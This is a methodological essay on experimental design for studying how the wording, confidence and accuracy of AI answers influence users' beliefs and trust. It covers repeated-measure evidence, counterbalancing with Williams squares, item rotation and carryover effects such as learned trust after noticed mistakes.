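If a company is deciding whether its chatbot should always have a warm tone, each user will see either the warm version or the neutral one. The relevant effect is therefore the difference between two groups who each see only one style, preferably over many answers, because the effect may change with repetition. For example, after a dozen answers that all begin with "I'm not sure", users may treat the phrase as a habit and ignore it. A between-subjects experiment with one answer per person would miss this, because it measures only a first impression.

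### Experiments that compared the designs

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested these worries in six survey experiments that compared the usual design, which measures an opinion once, with designs that measure it repeatedly. Repeated measurement tended to give the same results with much better precision.

Participants saw both versions of a question in only one of the six experiments. One version asked about government spending on "welfare" and the other about spending on "assistance to the poor". In Liu and Zhang's reanalysis of the 453 people who saw both, the difference on a three-point scale was −0.289 (standard error 0.070) using only their first answers and −0.278 (standard error 0.033) using both answers. The close match is reassuring, but one experiment isn't enough to establish a general rule.

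*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a much larger test, run in the summer of 2024. It recruited 13,163 American adults through AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits members by random sampling, and the online services Prolific and Lucid. Everyone took part in six experiments. Software randomly chose two in which to measure the person's opinion once and four in which to measure it twice. Measuring twice meant asking the question before and after giving some information in three of the six experiments, and asking both versions of a question in the other three.

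These are the results from Prolific for the three experiments with two versions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Experiment | Effect when people saw one version | Effect when people saw both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | 0.165 | 0.110 | −33% |
| Affirmative action for women or for racial minorities | 0.094 | 0.053 | −43% |
| Opioid clinic two miles or a quarter of a mile away | 0.071 | 0.126 | +77% |

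Across all six experiments and three samples, the effect was smaller with repeated measurement in 16 of 18 comparisons. The pooled reduction was 20% (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). This is good evidence that repeated measurement usually shrinks effects of this kind.

The evidence from the three experiments that showed people both versions is weaker. Their pooled reduction was 14.9%, and the p-value of 0.153 implies an interval from a reduction of about 35% to an increase of about 5%. Leaving out the clinic result from Prolific gives a clear reduction of 22.7%, but dropping a result because it doesn't fit is hard to justify.

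Seeing both distances may have made distance seem more important, which would explain why the effect grew. But the clinic effect rose by only 8% in the Lucid sample and fell by 11% in the AmeriSpeak one. The growth could also be due to chance. If repeated measurement made no difference anywhere, at least one of 18 independent comparisons would have a p-value as low as this one (0.004) about 7% of the time.

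The figures above come from a February 2025 draft. The *American Political Science Review* published the study in 2026 under the title *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. Liu and Zhang, who cite the published article, also put the reduction at roughly 20%.

Jordan and colleagues looked for signs that people's wish to be consistent caused the reduction. In the before-and-after experiments, they asked people whether their opinion had changed. Among those who answered correctly, repeated measurement reduced the effect by 54%, compared with 2% among everyone else. This fits the idea that people stick to answers they remember, but the researchers call it only suggestive. They asked the question after the treatment, and the treatment may have affected who answered correctly.

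The effects shrank slightly more when more questions separated the two measurements. However, most people finished the whole survey in five to ten minutes, so even the longest gaps were short.

### Weighing bias against precision

A slightly biased estimate can still be closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. The usual measure of total error is

Mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose that hedging reduces belief shift by 6 points for people who see only one wording, and that showing people both wordings shrinks this effect by 20%, to 4.8 points. The bias is then 1.2 points. Suppose also that belief shift has a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the within-subjects design halves the standard error, as repeated measurement did on average in Jordan and colleagues' data. The square root of the mean squared error gives the typical error in points:

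| Participants | Between subjects | Within subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

With 400 people, the within-subjects design is clearly more accurate despite its bias. The two designs are equally accurate at about 1,300 people, and beyond that the between-subjects design is more accurate. More generally, under these assumptions, the within-subjects design has the smaller total error unless the between-subjects design would find an effect more than 4.3 times its standard error, and few experiments on wording have that much power.

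Researchers have even more reason to use repeated measurement if they only want to know whether an effect exists. In a simulation by Jordan and colleagues with about 400 people and a modest effect, the usual design detected the effect 52% of the time and the repeated design 89%. They recommend repeated measurement in most cases, except when a study with a large sample needs the exact size of a large effect or when the topic is very sensitive.

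### How far this evidence applies to AI answers

These are survey experiments about political opinions, not AI studies, so the 20% figure shouldn't be used to correct results from AI experiments. But the before-and-after experiments, in which the first rating reduced effects by 21%, resemble a trial in which someone rates a claim, reads an AI answer and rates the claim again. The reduction could be larger in a study like Wu and colleagues', where the first slider setting stayed visible and participants didn't have to remember it.

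Someone who has just given an opinion on "welfare" may feel obliged to give the same one on "assistance to the poor". This pressure to be consistent should be weaker when a participant reads a hedged answer about rivers and then a plain one about planets, because they have no earlier opinion to match. But the participant still sees both wordings and can compare them.

In AI experiments, all the answers seem to come from one system, and participants form an opinion of it as they go. An answer that sounds unsure or is plainly wrong can change how they read the next one, so an earlier condition can bias the estimate for a later one. This is mostly not a problem in the survey experiments.

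A researcher could test for such differences by giving some participants only one wording. But with the same standard deviation of 25 points and one judgement per person, detecting a bias of 1.2 points with 80% power would take more than 13,000 people in the between-subjects group alone. A smaller test could still reveal a serious problem, such as an effect that reverses when people see only one wording.

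### Mixed designs

A mixed design varies some features between people and others within each person. The choice for each feature depends on causal transience, List's term for the assumption that a condition's effect doesn't outlast its trial or depend on the other conditions a person sees. A hedge in one answer may roughly satisfy this assumption, but a statement that the AI is 95% accurate doesn't, because participants can't forget it when the next trial gives a different number.

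Features that teach a lasting lesson about the AI should therefore vary between people, while features of single answers can vary within them:

| Feature | Where to vary it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, detail or sources of one answer | Within | The feature belongs to that answer |
| Whether one answer is correct | Within | Participants may not notice, though an obvious error can lower later trust |
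| Stated accuracy of the AI | Between | It affects how people read every later answer |
| Persona, such as a name or a constant warm tone | Between | People form an impression of the whole system |
| Feedback on whether answers were right | Between | It teaches people how far to trust the AI |
| Share of wrong answers, or whether hedges tend to accompany errors | Between | People can learn the pattern only over many trials |

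The same feature can vary within or between participants, depending on the question. To study hedging in individual answers, an experiment can show each participant some answers that hedge and some that don't. Studying a chatbot's policy of hedging every answer requires different participants for each policy.

This arrangement affects precision as well. Suppose half the participants read a notice about the AI's error rate, and everyone makes one judgement of a hedged answer and one of a plain one. The three effects have these variances:

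| Effect | Variance | At ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (within) | 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N | 1σ²/N |
| Notice (between) | 2σ²(1 + ρ)/N | 3σ²/N |
| Interaction: whether the notice changes the effect of wording | 8σ²(1 − ρ)/N | 4σ²/N |

Stable differences between people cancel in the interaction because the researcher compares the average within-person difference in one group with that in the other. With four separate groups and one judgement per person, the variance of the interaction would be 16σ²/N, which is four times as large at this correlation.

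In the invented study, each participant should see every combination of wording and correctness, since both are features of single answers and the researcher mainly wants to know how they interact. If the study also tests whether disclosing the error rate helps, some participants should see the disclosure and others should not.

A researcher who also wants to know how a chatbot that always hedges affects people could add two groups, one that sees only hedged answers and one that sees only plain ones. Suppose 300 people see all three wordings and 150 join each new group. With a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.27, the margin of error for the difference between hedged and plain answers is about 1.7 points among those who see every wording and 3.3 points between the new groups. If hedging reduces influence by 6 points among people who see all three wordings but hardly at all when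 every answer is hedged, its effect probably depends on the contrast with more confident answers. A company that made its chatbot hedge every answer would then lose most of that reduction.

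## Counterbalancing orders and items

Each participant in the invented study reads two answers in each of the six conditions. The researcher has to decide where each condition appears in the sequence, which conditions come before which, and which of the 12 claims go with each condition. Researchers often use "counterbalanced" to describe all three, but a study can balance one and leave the others fixed.

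### Position, precedence and pairing

A condition's position is its place in the session. Suppose everyone reads the four hedged answers first, then the four plain ones, then the four emphatic ones. If tiredness reduces movement by half a point with each trial, the plain answers lose 2 points relative to the hedged ones, because they come four trials later on average. The true gap of 6 points between them would then be measured as 4.

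Precedence is the order in which conditions directly follow one another. Suppose an emphatic incorrect answer makes people warier, so they move 3 points less on the next trial. If a hedged correct answer always comes next, only that condition loses the 3 points. In the invented results, plain correct answers move people 16 points and hedged correct answers move them 12, so the measured gap would be 7 points instead of 4.

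Always pairing the same claims with the same conditions can cause the largest errors. Suppose each condition always has its own two claims, and how far an answer moves people varies between claims with a standard deviation of 10 points. The typical error in a comparison between two conditions is then √(10²/2 + 10²/2) = 10 points, larger than the 6-point effect of hedging. Recruiting more participants doesn't reduce this error, because every participant sees the same pairings.

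Nisbet (1939) compared four kinds of spelling test in a study that counterbalanced the word lists but probably not the order of the tests, as described in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research* (Richardson, 2018). Nisbet divided 100 words into four lists of similar difficulty and 80 pupils into four groups, and gave each group a different list with each test. Each kind of test was therefore used with all the words and all the pupils. But all four groups apparently took the tests in the same order, so practice or boredom could have affected the last test more than the first.

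### Six orders instead of 720

Full counterbalancing uses every possible order of the conditions equally often, as defined in *PLanet* (2025), which presents a programming language for assigning people to conditions. Three conditions have 6 possible orders, but six have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720, so the invented study would need at least 720 participants to use them all. Across all 12 trials, with each condition appearing twice, there are about 7.5 million possible orders.

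With six conditions, a Latin square needs only six orders. It is a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column. If the rows are orders, the columns are positions, and the symbols are conditions, each condition appears once in each position.

The six conditions are numbered 0 (hedged correct), 1 (hedged incorrect), 2 (plain correct), 3 (plain incorrect), 4 (emphatic correct) and 5 (emphatic incorrect). The simplest Latin square starts with the row 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and shifts it by one place each time, so the next row is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0. This balances position but not precedence, because condition 0 directly follows condition 5 in five of the six orders and comes first in the other. In the example of the wary participants, hedged correct answers would still lose 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 points, and the other conditions would lose nothing.

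The psychologist Bugelski pointed out this weakness in 1949, but researchers still use such squares. Richardson found 26 education studies whose reports showed how the researchers had chosen their square, and in 18 of them the researchers had shifted a single sequence. *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research* describes a recent example, in which six groups of players go through six categories of settings and category S2 comes directly after S1 in five of the six groups. The study also uses three other measures against order effects, but the square alone barely varies which category comes directly after which.

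### Building a Williams square

*Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) showed how to balance precedence as well. For six conditions, the first row can be 0, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, which zigzags between the low and high numbers. Each later row adds 1 to every number in the row above, modulo 6, so 5 becomes 0.

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
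|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The method works because the steps between neighbours in the first row, counted modulo 6, include each number from 1 to 5 exactly once. The step from 0 to 1 is 1, the step from 1 to 5 is 4, and the step from 5 to 2 is −3, which is the same as 3 modulo 6. The last two steps are 2 and 5. Adding 1 to every number leaves the steps unchanged, so down the square each step starts once from each of the six conditions. That makes 5 × 6 = 30 different pairs, which is also the number of neighbouring pairs in the square, so every condition directly follows every other condition once.

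We can check this by listing what comes directly after each condition. A dash means that the condition comes last in that order.

| Condition | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | – | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | – |
| 3 | – | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | – | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | – | 1 | 3 | 0 |

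Each row contains the other five conditions once. In the example of the wary participants, all five conditions that can follow an emphatic incorrect answer now lose the same 0.5 points, so the comparison between hedged and plain answers stays correct. (Balance spreads carryover but doesn't remove it, and Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, show that it cancels only if it is symmetric.)

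An old objection to squares like this one comes from Ronald Fisher, who brought Latin squares into modern experiments and insisted that researchers draw their square at random from all the possible ones. A random draw would almost never produce a Williams square. Richardson notes that rearranging the last five columns of a balanced 6 × 6 square gives 120 squares, and only four of them are balanced for precedence. Researchers therefore have to choose between Fisher's rule and balanced precedence. Balanced precedence seems more valuable in an experiment on AI answers, because one bad answer can easily affect how people read the next.

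The researcher can still randomise which condition gets which number and which participant gets which row without disturbing the balance. In *The Construction of a Williams Design and Randomization in Cross-Over Clinical Trials*, Wang, Wang and Gong provide a program for the statistics package SAS that constructs the square at random and assigns people to its rows. The SAS documentation includes the square above, with its conditions numbered from 1 to 6.

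### Why an odd number of conditions needs two squares

With five conditions, the steps across a row would have to be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. They add up to 10, which is 0 modulo 5, so the row would end on the condition it started with, but each condition can occur only once in a row. The same problem arises with any odd number of conditions n, because the steps from 1 to n − 1 add up to n × (n − 1)/2, which is a multiple of n when n is odd. With six conditions, the steps add up to 15, or 3 modulo 6, which is why the first row above starts at 0 and ends at 3.

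The solution is to use two squares, each containing the pairs of adjacent conditions that the other lacks. The zigzag row for five conditions is 0, 1, 4, 2, 3, with steps of 1, 3, 3 and 1. The same row backwards is 3, 2, 4, 1, 0, with steps of 4, 2, 2 and 4. Building a square from each row gives ten orders, in which every condition directly follows every other condition twice. Williams gives the general rule that, for n conditions, n orders are enough when n is even and 2n are necessary when n is odd.

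This rule has exceptions that rarely matter in practice. Ollis and Tripp (2018) report in *The Spectrum of Group-Based Complete Latin Squares* that other constructions produce a single balanced square for every odd number that isn't prime, such as 9 or 15. None exists for 3, 5 or 7, and the question was still open for larger primes when they wrote.

With three conditions, the two squares contain all six possible orders, so a Williams design is the same as full counterbalancing. *Ptolemy* (2026) used one to compare three interfaces for exploring data. Twelve participants were enough to give each order to two people, so each interface came first, second and third four times and directly followed each of the others four times. The experimenters also used three datasets, placing each one four times in each position and pairing datasets with interfaces as evenly as possible.

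### Rotating the 12 claims

For the pairing, the researcher divides participants among six lists. Claim 1 appears in condition 0 on list 1, in condition 1 on list 2, and so on, and the other claims rotate in the same way from different starting points. These are the claims that appear in each condition:

| Condition | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 | List 5 | List 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
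| 0: hedged, correct | 1, 7 | 6, 12 | 5, 11 | 4, 10 | 3, 9 | 2, 8 |
| 1: hedged, incorrect | 2, 8 | 1, 7 | 6, 12 | 5, 11 | 4, 10 | 3, 9 |
| 2: plain, correct | 3, 9 | 2, 8 | 1, 7 | 6, 12 | 5, 11 | 4, 10 |
| 3: plain, incorrect | 4, 10 | 3, 9 | 2, 8 | 1, 7 | 6, 12 | 5, 11 |
| 4: emphatic, correct | 5, 11 | 4, 10 | 3, 9 | 2, 8 | 1, 7 | 6, 12 |
| 5: emphatic, incorrect | 6, 12 | 5, 11 | 4, 10 | 3, 9 | 2, 8 | 1, 7 |

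Every participant judges all 12 claims once. Each of the 72 answers is on exactly one list, so with 300 participants each answer gets 50 readers. A claim that is unusually hard to believe affects all six conditions equally.

Claims 1 and 7 always share a condition, as do 2 and 8, and so on. The researcher should therefore number the claims at random, so that related claims, such as the two about rivers, are paired only by chance. *OneStop*, a study of eye movements during reading, used the same scheme on a larger scale. It rotated 54 paragraphs through six conditions by stacking nine 6 × 6 Latin squares, and shuffled the rows of each square to avoid patterns in difficulty.

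Showing each person every claim in all six conditions would also balance the pairing, but *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm* recommends against repeating items where possible, because people can start to track the pattern. In the invented study, someone who read that the Mekong is longer and later that the Danube is longer would know that one answer was wrong.

The lists assign claims to conditions, and the Williams square sets the order of the conditions. Combining six lists with six orders gives 36 schedules. A participant with list 1 and order 1 would judge claims 1, 2, 6, 3, 5 and 4, then repeat the same order of conditions with claims 7, 8, 12, 9, 11 and 10. For each pair of claims, the software can randomly decide which one comes in the first half. The join between the halves adds a transition, here from condition 3 to condition 0, so the conditions no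 longer precede one another exactly equally often. Renumbering the conditions for each batch of participants spreads this small imbalance across the conditions.

To use every schedule equally often, the researcher needs a multiple of 36 participants, such as 288 or 324 instead of 300. Smaller studies need a design with fewer schedules. *Pairs of Latin Squares to Counterbalance Sequential Effects* (Lewis, 1989) describes a way to balance precedence and pairing together. *A method for simultaneously counterbalancing condition order and assignment of stimulus materials* (Zeelenberg and Pecher, 2014) extends the balance to conditions further apart in the session. Zeelenberg and Pecher also observe that most studies balance only the order or only the pairing.

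Rotation stops differences between claims from favouring a condition, but those differences still add noise unless the analysis accounts for them. Richardson gives a made-up example in which six people read three passages under three kinds of instruction. Including the passages in the analysis reduces the unexplained variance from 28.0 to 1.3, and the p-value for the instructions falls from 0.26 to below 0.001. Only 17 of the 42 education studies he checked for this reported including their Latin square in the analysis.

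### A fresh shuffle for each participant

Alternatively, software can shuffle the conditions and claims separately for each participant, as Kim and colleagues did with their questions. This is simpler and works with any number of people and trials, but it achieves balance only on average. With 12 participants, there is an 11% chance that a given condition never comes first.

If the claims again differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each condition gets two of them, they add this much typical error to a comparison between two conditions:

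| How claims meet conditions | 12 participants | 300 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Same pairing for everyone | 10 points | 10 points |
| Random pairing for each participant | 2.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Six lists, used equally often | 0 | 0 |

The large improvement comes from breaking up the fixed pairing, which both methods do. Lists then remove a further error of 2.9 points in the small study but only 0.6 points in the large one. They can't make a 12-person study reliable, because it would still have plenty of noise from other sources. Excluding participants can also upset the exact balance, because no scheme can ensure that exclusions come equally from every list.

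It is harder to balance which condition comes before which within one person's session. Brooks, in *Counterbalancing for serial order carryover effects in experimental condition orders*, imagines a condition A that scores 100 after another A trial and 10 after a B trial. If five of ten A trials follow another A, the average is 55, but if seven do, it is 73. For each of c conditions to follow every condition equally often, including itself, a single sequence needs a × c² + 1 trials, where a is a whole number. With six conditions, that means at least 37 trials. Each person in the invented study has only twelve, so the study has to achieve this balance by combining different people's orders.

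With around 300 participants, the six lists are still worth using, because the software only has to count how many people have had each one. Random orders would do little harm in a sample this large, but the researcher may not want to allow every order. When six of the 12 answers are wrong, a random order starts with three wrong answers one time in 11 (6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10). About 27 of 300 participants would get such an order, and they might distrust the AI for the rest of the session.

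Software can reject orders that start with three wrong answers and draw again, but if it rejects only these, wrong answers would make up 45% of the first three trials and about 52% of the rest, so accuracy would depend on position. Also rejecting orders that start with three correct answers restores the even split. *SweetPea* (Musslick, Cherkaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a programming language in which researchers can state such constraints directly.

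The Williams square above happens to avoid the problem. Its even numbers are correct answers and its odd numbers are wrong ones, so each order runs either correct, wrong, wrong, correct, correct, wrong or the opposite. Nobody reads more than two wrong answers in a row, even across the join. To keep this property, the researcher should randomly assign the even numbers to the correct conditions and the odd numbers to the wrong ones.

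Constraints can also apply to the items. Palod and colleagues showed everyone the same four problems and drew four more at random for each participant, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, so that everyone saw the same share of errors. The analysis in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* relied on a final trial that came after several introductory ones. If participants had felt less sure about the final question, the effect of the question would have been confused with the effect of its position. The experimenters therefore selected questions that each participant had answered most confidently, three correctly and three incorrectly.

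### Counterbalanced trials with possibly fixed claims

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested how an AI's displayed reasoning affects whether people accept its answers. Each of the 68 participants completed six trials, one for every combination of correct or flawed reasoning with one of three certainty cues: a closing sentence in which the AI sounded certain about its reasoning, one in which it sounded hesitant, or no such sentence. Separate groups saw the reasoning immediately, after a delay, or on request.

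The researchers write that they counterbalanced the trial order so that leftover differences between claims would not systematically favour a condition. Changing the order can't achieve this unless the claims also rotate across conditions. If one claim always comes with the certain cue, its differences from the other claims remain tied to that condition, whether it appears in the first trial or the sixth.

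Sun and colleagues could have rotated the claims across conditions, because they wrote both correct and flawed reasoning for every claim, and a one-sentence cue could go with any claim. But they describe counterbalancing only the order of trials and mention neither lists nor a random pairing of claims with conditions, so it is unclear whether they rotated the claims.

This matters because the differences are small. Each cue condition had 136 trials (68 × 2), and participants accepted the answer in 91% of trials without a cue (about 124), 96% with the certain cue (about 130) and 84% with the uncertain cue (about 114). If the pairing was fixed, each cue appeared with only two claims, and ten more people doubting a single claim would explain the whole drop after uncertain cues. The ratings of trust and confidence moved in the same direction as acceptance, but a doubtful claim could lower those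 too. If the claims rotated, the results are fairly good evidence that the cues themselves had an effect. The comparison between the three ways of showing the reasoning is safer either way, since every group went through all six combinations.

The high acceptance rate also makes the cues hard to compare. Starting from 91%, the certain cue could raise acceptance by at most 9 points, while the uncertain cue could lower it by up to 91. The uncertain cue looks stronger in percentage points, with a change of −7 against +5 for the certain cue. But the certain cue looks stronger in odds (acceptances divided by rejections), which it multiplied by about 2.4, while the uncertain cue divided them by about 1.9. Using claims that fewer people accept without a cue would have left room for change in both directions.

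The flawed reasoning didn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, either. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the AI is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed version puts Miami in California, then notes that the city is on the Atlantic and still correctly answers no. Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. If the other questions were like this one, people who rejected an answer because of its flawed reasoning were rejecting a correct answer, which is under-reliance. To find out whether a certain tone makes people accept mistakes, the researchers would have needed trials with wrong answers.

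## Dealing with the effect of earlier trials on later ones

Before participants in the invented study read the ninth answer, they have read eight others, about four of them wrong. Balanced orders spread the effects of these earlier answers across conditions but don't remove them. Some kinds of effects may still bias the comparison between hedged, plain and emphatic answers.

### Practice, fatigue, contrast and learned trust

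| Effect | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | How many trials came before | People get quicker at finding the AI's verdict in its answer |
| Fatigue | How many trials came before | People stop weighing each answer carefully |
| Contrast | How the earlier answers sounded | "I'm not sure" seems weaker after "Without a doubt" |
| Learned trust | How accurate the earlier answers seemed | Someone who notices a mistake moves less after the next answer |

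A balanced or random order keeps practice and fatigue from biasing the comparison if they affect every condition equally. Contrast and learned trust depend on which answers came before, so they can affect one condition more than another even when the order is balanced.

In real data, the four are hard to tell apart. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) had 917 people answer questions about news and history videos in three rounds, most of them with an AI assistant. People were faster and more accurate in the second and third rounds than in the first, which looks like practice. The share of answers for which they asked the AI without watching the relevant part of the video also rose by 15 to 17 percentage points from the first round to the third. People may have got better at using the assistant, grown tired of watching videos,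 or come to trust the AI more.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found a decline in an experiment with 455 people, and the proposed explanation is fatigue. Participants made eight decisions about personal finance. Each time, they chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then switch. The AI recommended only sound options, and participants never learned whether their choices were right. One group received advice on every decision. In the other group, the AI abstained on two of the middle four decisions.

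Among the 115 participants who rated their financial skills most highly, some always received advice from the AI, while for others the AI sometimes abstained. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early in the session and 41.4% of the time later. In the group with abstentions, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The later gap of 25.8 points is statistically significant (p = 0.013), but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup. The decline in the first group is less certain (p = 0.08), and the last two decisions came from a different set of scenarios, which could explain part of it.

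Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another. The self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), but the researchers estimate that the lower burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 points, whereas the two groups of experts differed by 15 points on the final two decisions. Participants may also have learned to distrust the AI. The AI that always gave advice sometimes told people to switch from one good choice to another, which a confident participant could easily take for a mistake. The researchers found no link between the number of such disagreements and later acceptance, but they had few people to test this with.

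### What a noticed mistake does to the next answer

Losing some trust after a mistake is reasonable. Suppose a participant thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI is a good one, and otherwise it is a poor one. Out of 100 answers, a good AI gives 95 right ones, 4 wrong ones with a hedge and 1 wrong one that sounds confident. A poor AI gives 50 right ones, 25 hedged wrong ones and 25 confident wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is good changes as follows:

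- after a right answer, from 80% to 88%
- after a hedged wrong answer, from 80% to 39%
- after a confident wrong answer, from 80% to 14%

A mistake therefore lowers trust much more than a right answer raises it, and a confident mistake lowers it the most. In this example, five right answers in a row would restore nearly all the trust lost after a confident mistake.

Real recovery can be slower. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated AI that answered 60 made-up questions and showed a confidence percentage with each answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then saw the result. For one group, the confidence percentages were informative throughout. For another, they were informative for the first ten questions, then high for five wrong answers, then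 informative again for the last 45. Bets averaged about 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second.

The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Change in bets afterwards | Average bet up to trial 40 | Average bet after trial 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ |
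| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ |

The drop in bets after a single mistake was not clearly different from zero (p = 0.24), and more than five mistakes did not lower bets further. After five mistakes, people's bets stayed low until the end of the session, even though they recovered their ability to judge the AI. In the last 20 trials, they judged its answers correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% in the group that saw no such mistakes.

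Correct answers given with too little confidence also reduced bets, but by less. Distrust spread between topics. When the AI made confident mistakes only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. A researcher therefore can't assume that an obvious mistake about rivers won't affect how much people trust the next answer, about planets.

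### Why feedback strengthens learned trust

Participants in the betting game learned the truth after every trial, so they noticed every mistake. Without feedback, a mistake affects the next trial only if the participant happens to know the answer is wrong or the answer contradicts itself.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this difference directly. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for answers the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, and students saw the correct answer after each one. When the AI disagreed with them, it won them over this often:

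| The AI's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

Each percentage is based on only about 20 people, and the differences in the first column can't be due to learned trust because nobody had received any feedback yet. The changes from the first column to the second are better evidence of learned trust. The percentage rose 15 points for the AI that was always right and fell more than 20 points for each of the other two.

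In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the AI disagreed with each student's answer to a question they had felt unsure about. It persuaded 95% of the students who had seen it be right every time, 80% of those who had seen a mixed record, and 61% of those who had seen it make four mistakes in a row. Feedback therefore made students warier, but most still followed an AI that had been wrong every time.

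Without feedback, the AI's record no longer helped people in the study decide when to follow it. They followed a helpful AI 38% of the time and an unhelpful one 48% of the time, compared with 67% and 21% when they had feedback.

Feedback can also build trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust generally grew as people saw an AI perform accurately, but dropped on the next task when they had trusted the AI and it had done worse than they would have alone.

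### When a reliable assistant becomes deceptive

In Møller and colleagues' video experiment, one group's assistant was helpful for two rounds, then without warning gave plausible but false answers in the third. Participants who answered without watching the relevant part of the video were right only about 20% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points below similar participants who had no AI. Their confidence hardly changed, and the average stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every group. A few people did become more careful. For short videos, people checked 15.7% of answers against the video after asking the deceptive assistant, compared with 7.9% after asking the helpful one.

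Møller and colleagues attribute this over-reliance partly to trust that people had built up in the first two rounds. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show that the helpful rounds mattered, because no group used the deceptive assistant in the first round. People might have believed the false answers from the start. The finding that 48% of people followed a consistently unhelpful AI without feedback suggests that a good record isn't necessary. But the videos let people verify the early answers, so a good record may have mattered more in this experiment. Randomly assigning the deception to the first, second or third round would show whether the earlier helpful rounds increased over-reliance.

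### Why influence rose during Wu and colleagues' experiment

In Wu and colleagues' experiment on detail and confidence, belief shift increased by 0.15 points per trial (standard error 0.05). From the first of the 25 trials to the last, that is a rise of 3.6 points (95% interval about 1 to 6), which is about as large as the effect of high detail (3.72 points) or of high rather than low confidence (3.42). Participants' ratings of how much the AI had influenced them also rose, by 0.11 points per trial.

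Learned trust is an obvious possible explanation for the rise, because the AI was right about every fact. Participants received no feedback, but they already agreed with the AI on 63% of the factual claims, so they often saw it confirm what they believed. If so, the rise should be steeper for facts than for opinions, where the AI agreed with them only half the time. It might still appear in both, since the software mixed the two tasks and trust gained in one could carry over to the other.

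Practice could have the same effect. Participants misread which side the AI took in about a tenth of trials, and if they got better at reading its answers, more of their movement would have been toward the AI's side. Fatigue could also contribute, because tired participants might find it easier to copy the AI than to think about the claim. In the finance experiment, however, the self-rated experts became less willing to follow advice as the session went on. Participants may also have gradually concluded that the researchers expected them to move the slider.

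The published analysis can't separate these explanations. Comparing the rise between the two tasks would help, as would checking whether misreadings became rarer. A new experiment could also randomly assign some participants to an AI that makes mistakes. If their belief shift rose as quickly as the other participants', learned trust would be an unlikely cause.

The rise doesn't bias the average comparison between framings, because the random order gave each framing early and late trials. But if hedges, for example, mattered a lot at first and hardly at all by the end, we would interpret the results differently. Wu and colleagues' model assumes the same rise for every framing, so it can't detect such a change unless an interaction between trial number and framing is added.

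### How perfectly balanced orders can give a biased estimate

Liu and Zhang analyze the effect of carryover in the simplest within-subjects design, which has two conditions and two orders. Suppose 400 people each read two wrong answers, one hedged and one emphatic, and half of them read the hedged one first while the other half read the emphatic one first. As in the invented results, the hedged answer on its own moves people 4 points and the emphatic one 14, so the true effect of emphasis, τ, is 10 points.

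Now suppose that reading the emphatic wrong answer reduces movement after the next answer by 3 points on average, because some people notice the mistake. The hedged wrong answer has no such effect, since the AI had warned them. The averages are then:

| Order | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged, then emphatic | 4 | 14 |
| Emphatic, then hedged | 14 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

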